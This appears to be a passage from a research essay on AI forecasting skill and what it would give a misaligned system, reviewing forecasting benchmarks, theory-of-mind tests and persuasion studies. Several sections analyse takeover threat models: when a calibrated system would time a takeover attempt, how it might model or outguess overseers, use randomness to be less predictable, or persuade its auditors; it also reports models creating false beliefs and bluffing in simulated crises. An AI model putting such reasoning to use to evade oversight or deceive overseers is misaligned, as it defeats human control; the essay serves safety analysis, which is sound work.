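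The estimate also assumes that the scaffold surrounds a strong model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that better prompting can't bring a weaker model up to the level of the best. But scaffolds have become more important now that most competitors use the best models. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus' best simple bot ranked 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

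The main difference between training and scaffolding, for the objection, is that a trained model keeps its better judgment in any other job people give it, whereas a scaffolded model loses the improvement when people remove the scaffold.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters, based on results from ForecastBench, its own continuing test. Half of the questions are about data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The top system was Cassi's. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but failing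 to find a clear difference is weaker evidence of parity than showing that two forecasters are equally accurate.

The superforecasters in ForecastBench made their predictions in July 2024, while today's AI systems answer later questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the criticism is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

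On the market questions, the problem is that forecasters receive the market price along with the question. In July, Cassi's system became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on these questions, and the institute considered this significant because they often require judgment about one-off events. But Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that simply repeating the market price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's 100-point index. ForecastBench's simple bots scored 51.5 without the price, about the same as always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than the score for copying it.

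Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus analysed, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, at 5.7 and 4.7 points above the score for copying the price. Both had seen the prices, so Cassi's system had no unfair advantage from them. But their scores measure how much each could add to someone else's good forecast, and the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

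### Metaculus's live tournaments

Metaculus has its professional forecasters answer new questions alongside the bots, which avoids the frozen baseline. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the tournament's questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It chose ten bots for the opposing team based on their results on other questions, and combined each team's forecasts into a single forecast per question.

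On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the professionals' probability. A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series so far:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
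| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave 50% to what happened, the bots typically gave it about 41%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would give it 49.9%. The scores for the first four seasons are too uncertain to show whether the bots were falling further behind, but the improvement by spring 2026 is much too large to be due to chance. The professionals' remaining lead in summer, 0.26 points per question, is tiny compared with the variation in scores between questions (p = 0.935).

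With so few questions, the professionals could still be moderately better. In spring, the margin of error ranged from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. The result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Good Judgment points out that Metaculus's questions are short-term, so the results don't measure how well bots forecast events several years away.

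Metaculus notes that human forecasters, including its professionals, use language models, and cites an experiment in which an AI assistant made people 24–28% more accurate. The human forecasters in the comparison are therefore probably more accurate than they would be without AI.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI systems also held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone, in August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, a competing company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

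## What predicting world events gives a misaligned system

The best AI forecasters now predict elections, prices and wars roughly as well as the best human forecasters. A misaligned system with that skill could use it to make money or to choose when to act.

Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that a startup founder told him about an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A misaligned system could use that much money to rent computers or pay people. But the founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for the rest. The stock market is much larger, and another founder claimed to be beating it by 25%, though Alexander notes that this could be luck.

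A system could also use forecasts of elections and wars to predict when governments will be distracted, or when a less strict regulator is likely to take office. But it can get such forecasts from others. Prediction markets publish their prices, and when Alexander tried FutureSearch's forecasting tool, an answer took five minutes and cost $8. Overseers can get the same forecasts, so being good at forecasting gives a system an advantage only where it can beat the forecasts available to anyone, or where nobody else is forecasting.

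### A probability is not a plan

Suppose a misaligned system wants a certain candidate to win an election because she has promised to scrap safety rules for AI, and it correctly estimates that she has a 40% chance. To decide whether to pay for advertisements, leak her rival's emails or do nothing, it also needs to know how much each action would change her chances, and what would happen if someone traced the action back to it. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) makes a similar distinction within strategic reasoning, between modelling other agents and choosing the best decision given what one expects of them.

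Conditional forecasts don't reliably show what effect an action would have. Alexander gives the example of a party that would nominate a socialist only during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the other party anyway. The socialist's chance of winning if nominated could then be higher than a rival's, even if the rival would be the stronger candidate in any given circumstances. A system trying to influence the election could therefore back the weaker candidate.

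FutureSearch added explicitly causal forecasts to its product after seeing a draft of Alexander's essay. Planners need these forecasts, so at least one company is already moving from prediction towards planning. But nobody can score a causal forecast, so training on resolved questions teaches plain forecasting much more directly.

### How well good forecasters understand leaders

A system may still learn something about strategy from forecasting wars, strikes and legislation, because the outcomes depend on what leaders want. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch (2026) examined this in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. They gave AI agents 1,417 questions from October 2025 about events up to the end of that year. Each agent could search and read a frozen collection of about 15 million web pages for up to ten rounds before giving a probability.

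They broke each agent's Brier score into parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{refinement} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Refinement measures how well a forecaster distinguishes events that will happen from events that won't, so a higher value is better. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, and it was about 0.20 here, judging by the published scores.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
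|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Grok was the best calibrated of the four but the least accurate overall, because its refinement was so low.

They also built a stronger forecaster, using methods such as averaging several runs, supplying forecasts on related questions and correcting for past miscalibration. It scored 0.119 and Opus scored 0.130 on the 1,367 questions that both completed. The gap of about 0.01 is what a forecaster would lose by being 10 percentage points off on every question, or 50 points off on one question in 25.

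Human experts then reviewed 130 of Opus's forecasts, chosen because they scored worst or fell furthest behind the stronger forecaster's. Including the second group reduced the risk of counting unforeseeable outcomes as Opus's mistakes. The experts thought most of the forecasts were good, but found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Some were general forecasting mistakes, such as relying on a historical average after the process behind it had changed. Most of the others were misjudgments about what leaders wanted or whether they would do what they said.

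In one case, a Nigerian lecturers' union had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president threatened to follow it with a total strike. Opus gave a 72% chance of a new strike by the end of the year. It had read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final reasoning and treated a bargaining threat as a commitment. The stronger forecaster gave 30%, noting that talks had made progress and that the union usually allowed the government a few weeks after suspending a warning strike. The two sides signed an agreement in December, without a new strike.

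In another case, a recycling bill in Brazil had repeatedly missed its scheduled votes, and Opus gave it a 30% chance of passing the lower house, while the stronger forecaster gave it 70%. Opus's forecast did not account for why the government might want the bill at that time. Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, and the house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

Forecasting skill doesn't guarantee strategic skill, since the most accurate of the four agents could still take a negotiator's threat at face value. But correcting such mistakes is one way to make forecasters more accurate, so people who set out only to improve forecasting may also teach models how leaders think. The size of this effect is uncertain because the questions are disproportionately about politics and policy, and the experts did not look for forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons.

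Even the stronger forecaster never had to choose an action, and neither the union nor the Brazilian government was reacting to it. Liptay and colleagues suggest adding conditional questions to a later version of the question set because such questions are harder and may be more useful for strategic decisions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the next version, BTF-3, consists of yes-or-no and numeric questions.

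### Calibration and the timing of an attempt

A misaligned system could also forecast its own chance of taking over. If it would gain *V* by succeeding and lose *L* by trying and failing, it does best to try when that chance is above *L*/(*V* + *L*). When the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose a misaligned system would have a 10% chance of succeeding if it tried to take over. If it is overconfident and believes the chance is 60%, it will act, and nine times out of ten it will fail. People will then know that AI systems attempt such things, and can shut the system down, tighten security or stop building more capable systems. A calibrated system will estimate its chance at about 10% and wait. Calibration therefore removes both the 10% risk of takeover from that attempt and the 90% chance of a warning.

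Which effect is larger depends on what happens next. Let *r* be the chance that AI takes over later if people get no warning, and let *w* be the share of that later risk that a failed attempt would remove. With a calibrated system that waits, the total risk is *r*. With the overconfident system, it is

$$0.10 + 0.90\,(1-w)\,r$$

If *r* is 30% and a failed attempt would halve it, the total risk from the overconfident system is 23.5%, so people are safer with it than with the calibrated one. If a failed attempt would remove only a tenth of the later risk, the total is 34.3%, and people are safer with the calibrated system. The two are equally dangerous when a failed attempt removes about 26% of the later risk. The overconfident system is also safer only if its early attempt is unlikely to succeed. If the true chance of success were 40%, the attempt alone would be riskier than waiting, however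 well people responded to a failure.

A warning does little good if people don't recognise it. Engineers who find that a model has tried to copy itself to another server might decide it was a software fault, patch it and carry on. The model could then keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in seven attempts would be 52%.

The later risk also depends on whether delay helps the system or its overseers. If monitoring improves quickly, a system that waits may never get a good opportunity. A calibrated system could foresee this. If it expects its developers to retrain it next month, it has little to gain by waiting and might knowingly act on a 10% chance of success. Calibration can also encourage an attempt by correcting underconfidence. If a system has a 60% chance of success but believes it has only a 30% chance, it will hold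 back until its judgment improves.

Refinement, the ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, is probably more dangerous than calibration. Suppose a system's opportunities succeed 10% of the time on average. If it is perfectly calibrated but has no refinement, it will give each one a 10% chance and never act. It needs refinement to find the rare opportunity with a 60% chance. Refinement also separated the better forecasters from the worse ones in FutureSearch's test.

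It isn't clear that training on world events would help a system judge its chances of a successful takeover. Calibration is easy to improve when there is a record to learn from. Metaculus found that adjusting bots' probabilities with a formula fitted to past results improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. A system planning its first takeover has no such record. It could try to build one through smaller acts of disobedience, but each would risk exposing it. OpenForecaster's better calibration carried over from news events to exam-style questions, but answering those is very different from predicting whether a secret plan that nobody has tried before will work.

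### Overconfident advisers

Overconfidence is also dangerous in an aligned AI. Suppose a company will train a more powerful model only if its AI adviser estimates at least a 95% chance that the safety measures will work. The adviser estimates 97% when the true chance is 80%, so the company goes ahead with a 20% risk of failure that neither intended to take. The same could happen if an AI is overconfident about a new institution it proposes for governing the technology. This may be a more likely problem than a scheming system, because an AI could easily be overconfident without having any hidden goals.

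An AI capable enough to cause a disaster might plausibly notice its own overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct it on questions with quick and plentiful feedback. A medical AI that predicts blood-test results, for example, can compare thousands of its predictions with the laboratory results. Decisions to build a much more powerful AI are rare, so they give little feedback, and a bad one may be impossible to reverse. Noticing a bias is also easier than removing it without damaging other abilities, and many very successful people are not especially well calibrated. The first AI systems that can do serious damage might also be poorly calibrated, even if much more capable ones later would not be.

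A different reply is that people often say "overconfident" when they mean "wrong". If everyone building AI lowered all their probabilities a little, their decisions might hardly change. A developer who wrongly expects early AI systems to solve the safety problems of later ones is mistaken about how the technology will develop, and calibration training wouldn't necessarily correct that. Looking for one's own mistakes might help more. Liptay and colleagues had a language model rank ten habits of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each forecast's written reasoning. Asking how the forecast might be wrong was among the top three in 38% of the stronger forecaster's explanations, but in under 10% of Opus's. However, the stronger forecaster had to write its explanations in a set format, which may account for some of the difference.

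Better calibration can improve an AI's advice, but it can also make a patient misaligned system more dangerous. Forecasting work adds little to either effect unless calibration carries over from news questions to unfamiliar plans. If it does carry over, the benefit applies wherever people rely on an AI's advice about a dangerous decision, while the danger arises only if a system is misaligned and has some opportunity to act. That is a reason to consider calibration protective on balance, provided that decision-makers listen to the advice.

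### Is there room above the human level?

All of this matters less if AI can't become much better than people at forecasting. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters, especially teams with simple software, at predicting events such as elections. They think geopolitical events have a high "irreducible error", meaning error from randomness in the events themselves, and that the best people are already close to this limit. They are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

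If good human teams already forecast world events nearly as well as possible, a misaligned AI couldn't predict a war much sooner than such a team could, and the team would learn little from an AI. But most officials don't consult superforecasters, so an AI that had reached the limit of forecasting could still tell them a great deal, or outguess them if it were misaligned.

The lowest expected Brier score a forecaster can achieve is *q*(1 − *q*), by reporting the true probability *q*. But *q* depends on what the forecaster knows. In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues found that the average score of models with research tools fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, as more news came out. Without the tools, their scores stayed flat. An AI that handled a ministry's confidential messages would have a lower minimum score than a team reading the newspapers,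 so this limit on forecasting reduces the danger least for systems with privileged access.

Alexander accepts that forecasting has a limit but sees no reason for it to lie at the human level. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, he points out that the best known human performance keeps rising. Someone in 1980 might have set the limit at the accuracy of professional pundits, and someone in 2010 at that of individual superforecasters, but well-organised teams have since done better. He concedes, though, that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left for improvement. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds a precedent from biology. People's accuracy at predicting the shapes of proteins levelled off at around 40%, and the AI system AlphaFold then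 reached about 90%. However, a protein's shape is stable, so a better method can find it, whereas an election result can depend on events that have not happened yet.

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, thinks elections are more typical. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most predictions people care about to forecasting next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly better than humans at forecasting in the next couple of years. He cites a study he co-wrote, which found that prediction markets were barely better than very simple statistical models at predicting American football games, baseball games and film revenues. He still expects AI to far surpass people at most other things, so a limit on forecasting would make only one of a misaligned system's abilities less dangerous.

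Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sports are a poor guide because leagues deliberately make games unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams even. In Reeves's sports data, markets beat a baseline of always answering 50% by about 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus questions, which are mostly geopolitical, professional forecasters beat the same baseline by 0.13. People have therefore already removed about three times as much uncertainty as one would think possible from the sports results.

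To estimate how much better AI could get at forecasting, Alexander uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, it will reach 56. If it improves by as much as Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, improved on ordinary superforecasters, it will reach 65. Alexander gets 85 from a comparison with chess, where computers can now start more than two pawns down and still beat the best humans. These are loose analogies, and Alexander admits that some of the figures are guesses.

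For events that a market puts at 50% and that do happen, he translates the three scores into average AI forecasts of 54%, 56% and 62%. The AI's forecasts for individual events would differ from 50% by more than these averages do. A calibrated forecaster that divides the market's even-odds events into two equal groups, and gives one 64% and the other 36%, will average 54% on those that happen. To average 62%, it must separate them into groups of about 75% and 25%. This could be a real advantage for a system waiting for the right moment, though its forecasts would still be far from certain.

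The 2026 results don't yet show who is right. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is already failing because AI now forecasts better than the median member of the public, but their prediction was about trained forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and we would see parity with trained forecasters whether AI is about to level off or to overtake them.

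The results suggest that individual models are not yet at the limit. Market prices still beat all 12 models in Forecast-Dojo, and FutureSearch's stronger forecaster beat the models it was built from, although its developers acknowledge that they may have overfitted it to their questions. Finding the limit is much harder. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of those questions all eight runs were on the wrong side of 50%. The necessary information may have been missing, Opus may have reasoned badly, or the outcome may have been unlikely, and we can't tell which from the scores.

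Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at forecasting at about 70%. He expects good evidence within a year and a decisive answer within two, as AI either pulls clearly ahead or stops improving. That answer would mainly concern tournament questions, which usually resolve within months. Alexander is much less sure that AI forecasters are good at predicting long-term or very unusual events. A takeover attempt would be unusual, and a patient system might wait years to make one.

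## Modelling opponents and other minds

An AI system's overseers watch what it does and respond when something looks wrong. To get past them, a misaligned system would have to predict how they would respond to its own actions. Most forecasting questions, such as those about elections, concern people who don't know the forecaster exists, so being good at them may not help much with this.

### Beliefs about beliefs

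Psychologists grade theory of mind by how many beliefs are nested inside one another. First-order theory of mind means working out what someone believes about the world, such as that Priya thinks the safe is locked. Second-order means working out what someone believes about another person's beliefs, such as that Priya thinks Tom thinks the safe is locked. A system that hides a file from an engineer needs only the first order, because it has to work out what she will see and conclude. A system that pretends not to have noticed a test needs the second, because it has to work out whether she thinks it believes it is being tested.

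Opponent modelling uses such beliefs to choose a move. If *P*(*r* | *a*) is the chance that the opponent gives reply *r* to move *a*, and *U*(*a*, *r*) is how good the result is for the player, the best move is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_r P(r \mid a)\,U(a, r)$$

The player predicts how the opponent would reply to each possible move, works out how good each move would be on average, and picks the best. A forecaster who knows only how the opponent usually behaves has to assign the same probabilities to the opponent's replies whichever move the player makes. This works as long as the opponent doesn't react to the player's move.

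The game of matching pennies shows what happens when the opponent reacts. Two players each put down a coin at the same time. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the second player shows heads 60% of the time out of habit. A first player who goes by this base rate will always show heads and win 60% of the rounds. Sooner or later the second player will notice and start showing tails every time, and the first player will then lose every round.

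Updating the base rate doesn't help much. If the second player showed 60 heads in the first 100 rounds and then switched to tails, heads would stay ahead in the count for another 20 rounds, and the first player would lose all of them. An opponent who understood the counting rule could switch back to heads as soon as tails took the lead. To get ahead again, the first player needs to model what the second player expects the first player to do. If she expects heads, she will show tails, so the first player should show tails too. This is second-order theory of mind, and it fails if she reasons one step further.

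The first player could also give up on prediction and toss the coin, which wins half the rounds whatever the opponent knows. But this safety has a price, because a player who tosses the coin can't exploit the opponent's habit:

| How often the first player shows heads | Wins against a fixed 60% habit | Wins against an opponent who has noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 75% | 55% | 25% |
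| 50% | 50% | 50% |

### From crowds to overseers

A crowd is easier to predict than an individual. If 10,000 people each have a 60% chance of voting and decide independently, turnout will be between 59% and 61% about 95% of the time. Real voters influence one another, so their turnout is less predictable, but many individual quirks still cancel out. For any one voter, the best available forecast may still be a 60% chance of voting.

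Named individuals are harder to predict, because the forecaster has to work out what a minister who might resign or a union leader who might call a strike wants, and what that person thinks their opponents will do. But these people leave a public record, and they aren't reacting to the forecaster.

The hardest person to predict is one who is watching the forecaster and reacting to it. Her past behaviour is a poor guide to how she will respond to something the forecaster has never tried. She also has good reason to be unpredictable, for example by inspecting at random or running tests that look like ordinary work.

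Ordinary forecasting questions fall in the first two groups. ForecastBench's questions about share prices are mostly about crowds, while many of FutureSearch's are about particular leaders and governments. Dealing with an overseer belongs in the third group. Developers can't easily make training questions for it from old news, because news articles don't record how an engineer would respond to something a new AI system might do.

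Some overseers are easier to predict. If hundreds of contractors check an AI system's work against written rules, the system could estimate how often the group flags each kind of behaviour. An engineer who follows the same routine every week is also fairly predictable until she has a reason to change it. Ordinary forecasting skill is therefore most useful against oversight that is routine and slow to adapt.

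### Should developers keep AI from modelling people?

The most drastic precaution would be to build AI that doesn't model people at all, or models them only crudely. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes an AI whose designers have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. ("Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited commands.) Such an AI would not understand its programmers well enough to manipulate them. It could still be extremely good with physical objects and technology, which might be enough for some very important achievements.

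Arbital calls this a very severe restriction. It would rule out some obvious ways of teaching an AI what people value, and designers would still have to solve most of the other safety problems. They would also need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a human, including when it was modelling something that people partly affect. If human monitors had to approve each new subject by hand, an AI that proposed one every second would soon overwhelm them.

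A commenter on the entry doubts that people would ever give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that is under control until it starts thinking about people. Such a system has something deeply wrong with it, which will probably cause trouble in some other way.

A behaviorist genie, meaning an AI that does not model minds in detail, would be nearly useless for forecasting human affairs. It could predict earthquakes and the weather, but even the price of flour depends on the decisions of farmers, traders and governments. Anyone who thinks AI must not model minds in detail should therefore object to most of what AI forecasting companies sell, not only to tools that simulate particular leaders.

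In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said his main concern was that overseers could not tell whether an AI was merely modelling people or manipulating them, even if they could partly observe its internal workings. An AI that predicts which explanation will convince an engineer has to represent what she knows and doubts, whether the explanation is true or false. Garrabrant thought that twenty years of hard work might enable researchers to tell an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he saw no hope of telling legitimate modelling of people from attempts to manipulate them. If he is right, overseers should treat any detailed thinking about people as a warning sign, because they might be able to enforce a limit on such thinking.

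Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that models people, but was much more optimistic about oversight. Researchers can train a system on situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, look inside it for signs of deception, and check what it would have done in other circumstances. Shah also thought that an AI limited to science would probably be uncompetitive, because an AI can learn general reasoning from people much more easily than it can discover it from scratch. Limiting an AI to science might also not protect people for long, because a system far more intelligent than people might want more resources and would then have a reason to learn about the humans who control those resources.

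In his third reply, which matters most for forecasting, Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people provide the training feedback. A physics system would learn little about people even if people graded its answers. Garrabrant objected that when people judge a system's reasoning as well as its results, the system also picks up information about the judges. Shah accepted this and guessed, using numbers he admitted were made up, that such feedback might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten but add only about 1% to a marketing system's.

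If Shah is right, developers can limit the risk by choosing which questions their forecasting systems are built to answer. Forecasting crop yields requires little modelling of other minds, while forecasting how a particular regulator would respond to a threat requires a lot. Forethought's scenario and intelligence tools would simulate individual actors and infer their motives, so they would be riskier than most plain forecasting. Shah thought it plausible that people should not build AI for tasks that come too close to manipulation.

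### How well language models track beliefs

Developers train large language models on vast amounts of human writing and have not tried to keep them from learning about people. It is less clear how well these models reason about other minds, because many tests are easier than they look. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", which has four layers of belief. If all four people watched the cake being moved and know that the others did too, the answer is just where the cake is. On the hardest level of one older test, only 2.5% of the questions required separate evidence for every layer.

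You and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that do require it and gave them to four leading models without any special prompting:

| Order of belief | GPT-6 Sol | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| First | 92.0% | 73.5% |
| Second | 62.0% | 44.6% |
| Third | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Fourth | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Fifth | 36.0% | 21.9% |

People did even worse on the hardest questions, answering about 9% correctly at the fourth and fifth orders combined, although they could not reread the stories. The models' weakness was also fairly easy to work around. In a study by You and colleagues, a model turned each story into a list of who saw what and who knew about it, and an ordinary program then looked up the answers. On fifth-order questions about written stories, GPT-6 Sol scored 90% with this scaffold, compared with 44% when it reasoned step by step. Overseers therefore shouldn't count on nested beliefs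 being too complicated for AI, especially since pretending not to notice a test requires only second-order reasoning.

Answering questions about beliefs is also different from acting on the answers. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the first "literal" theory of mind and the second "functional". They had older language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. LLAMA-2 70B predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time but hardly used the prediction. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, it averaged 0.03 points per round, compared with 1 for perfect play and 0 for random choice.

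Some newer tests show the same gap. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that have to coordinate in a simulated environment, reports that seven leading models answered an average of 45% of the questions about beliefs correctly on its hard tasks, but none completed any of the tasks on all three attempts. Gemini-Pro answered the most questions correctly, at 63.3%, but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. Some of these failures may be due to poor planning rather than a failure to use what the model had inferred about its partners.

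In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) told models to give characters particular beliefs without talking to them. For example, a model could give a character a false belief about where a clock was by letting her see it in a cupboard, sending her out of the room and then moving it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. When the goal was to create false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well at acting as at answering questions about the same situations.

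People still coped better than GPT-5 when Slater and colleagues changed the setting, for example from a hotel to a military base. Like the people, all the models were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. The characters in these tasks also only watched, whereas a real engineer who came back to find the clock gone might ask who had moved it.

### Playing against an opponent who adapts

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong et al., 2026) used a game that resembles oversight. In each of 150 rounds, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Language models and 67 people played the employee. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's choices and took into account how the employee would respond.

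GPT-5 earned about as much per round as people did (0.533 compared with 0.545). GPT-4.1 earned only 0.371, but this rose to 0.556 when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. Better predictions don't explain all of the improvement, because the same instruction also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance. Without the instruction, DeepSeek's model shirked in nearly every round, which makes an employee easy to catch, so part of the benefit may have come from the model varying its choices.

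In a second experiment, GPT-5 and people played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three different depths. GPT-5 beat the human average at every depth. It did better as the programs became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. However, people had only three seconds for each move, and GPT-5 had no time limit. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so today's best models may be considerably better.

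Language models can still be easy to exploit when they should be unpredictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies in which the first player gets an especially large prize for matching on one of the two options. The opponent knows about the prize too, so in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the first player still chooses each option half the time. When the prize was largest, the models chose the option that offered it in at least 95% of their answers, as 96% of people had in an earlier experiment. With a base prize of $100, an opponent who expected this could earn nearly $200 per round, compared with $150 in equilibrium.

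Many of the models had calculated the correct mix and then picked one option. One wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and added, "But since I have to pick one". Foster then gave the models a random-number tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it in most rounds, and an opponent could no longer clearly profit against them. Against the other four, an informed opponent could still earn 4–14% more than in equilibrium. Three of those four often chose without using the tool.

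This predictability helps overseers, who can run a model thousands of times and learn its habits. A misaligned system usually can't practise on its overseers like that without being noticed. But AI agents that can run code can already generate random numbers, which they could use to act less predictably, so overseers would be unwise to rely on this advantage.

Language models have also negotiated and bluffed for years. In 2022, Meta's CICERO played Diplomacy, a board game in which players make private agreements and often break them, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game in an online league. CICERO combined a language model with a separate planning program that predicted the other players' moves and chose CICERO's. General-purpose models can now attempt something similar without a separate planner.

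In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed its rival, forecast the rival's next action, announced its own intention publicly and then secretly chose what to do. Payne scored the actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

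Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Once a crisis had become nuclear, its actions were usually more aggressive than its announcements. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which a random accident in the simulation turned into all-out war. Gemini had wrongly predicted a conventional attack because it had noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened, and it relied on that habit continuing, as a player might in matching pennies.

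Payne interprets this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. But GPT-5.2 may not have planned the trap. It was just as restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, so the approaching deadline may have changed its behaviour. The simulation also made deception easy because models submitted an announcement and an action separately, and they were playing against other models, so their success doesn't show that they could predict a suspicious human.

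### Persuading people without understanding them

AI is already better than human experts at changing people's minds by text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Competitive debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters could choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned performance bonuses.

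Some of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it was no more persuasive than they were. Without the limits, the AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

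The number of claims each group made closely predicted how persuasive it was, and people were bad at noticing which claims were false. The AI seems to have won by saying more, and there was no sign that it understood its listeners better than the debaters did. An earlier experiment with 76,977 people, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), supports this. Telling models to provide facts and evidence made them 2.29 points more persuasive than a basic prompt did. Personalising messages with information such as a person's existing views, age and party added only 0.43 points.

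AI's advantage extends to behaviour, at least briefly. In another of the 2026 experiments, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and AI raised it by 21.3p. But about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could not detect an effect on a new donation decision. The effect of AI on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

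These results weaken the argument that mind-modelling is the most dangerous skill, since an AI can apparently influence strangers without much of it. They also suggest that limiting how much an AI can write to the people who decide whether to trust it would be an easy precaution. But an overseer differs from a stranger in a survey because she may work with the system for months, has reason to be suspicious and can check its claims. Giving her many facts might therefore persuade her less, and an accurate model of her might be more useful to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it.

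### Does forecasting practice improve mind-modelling?

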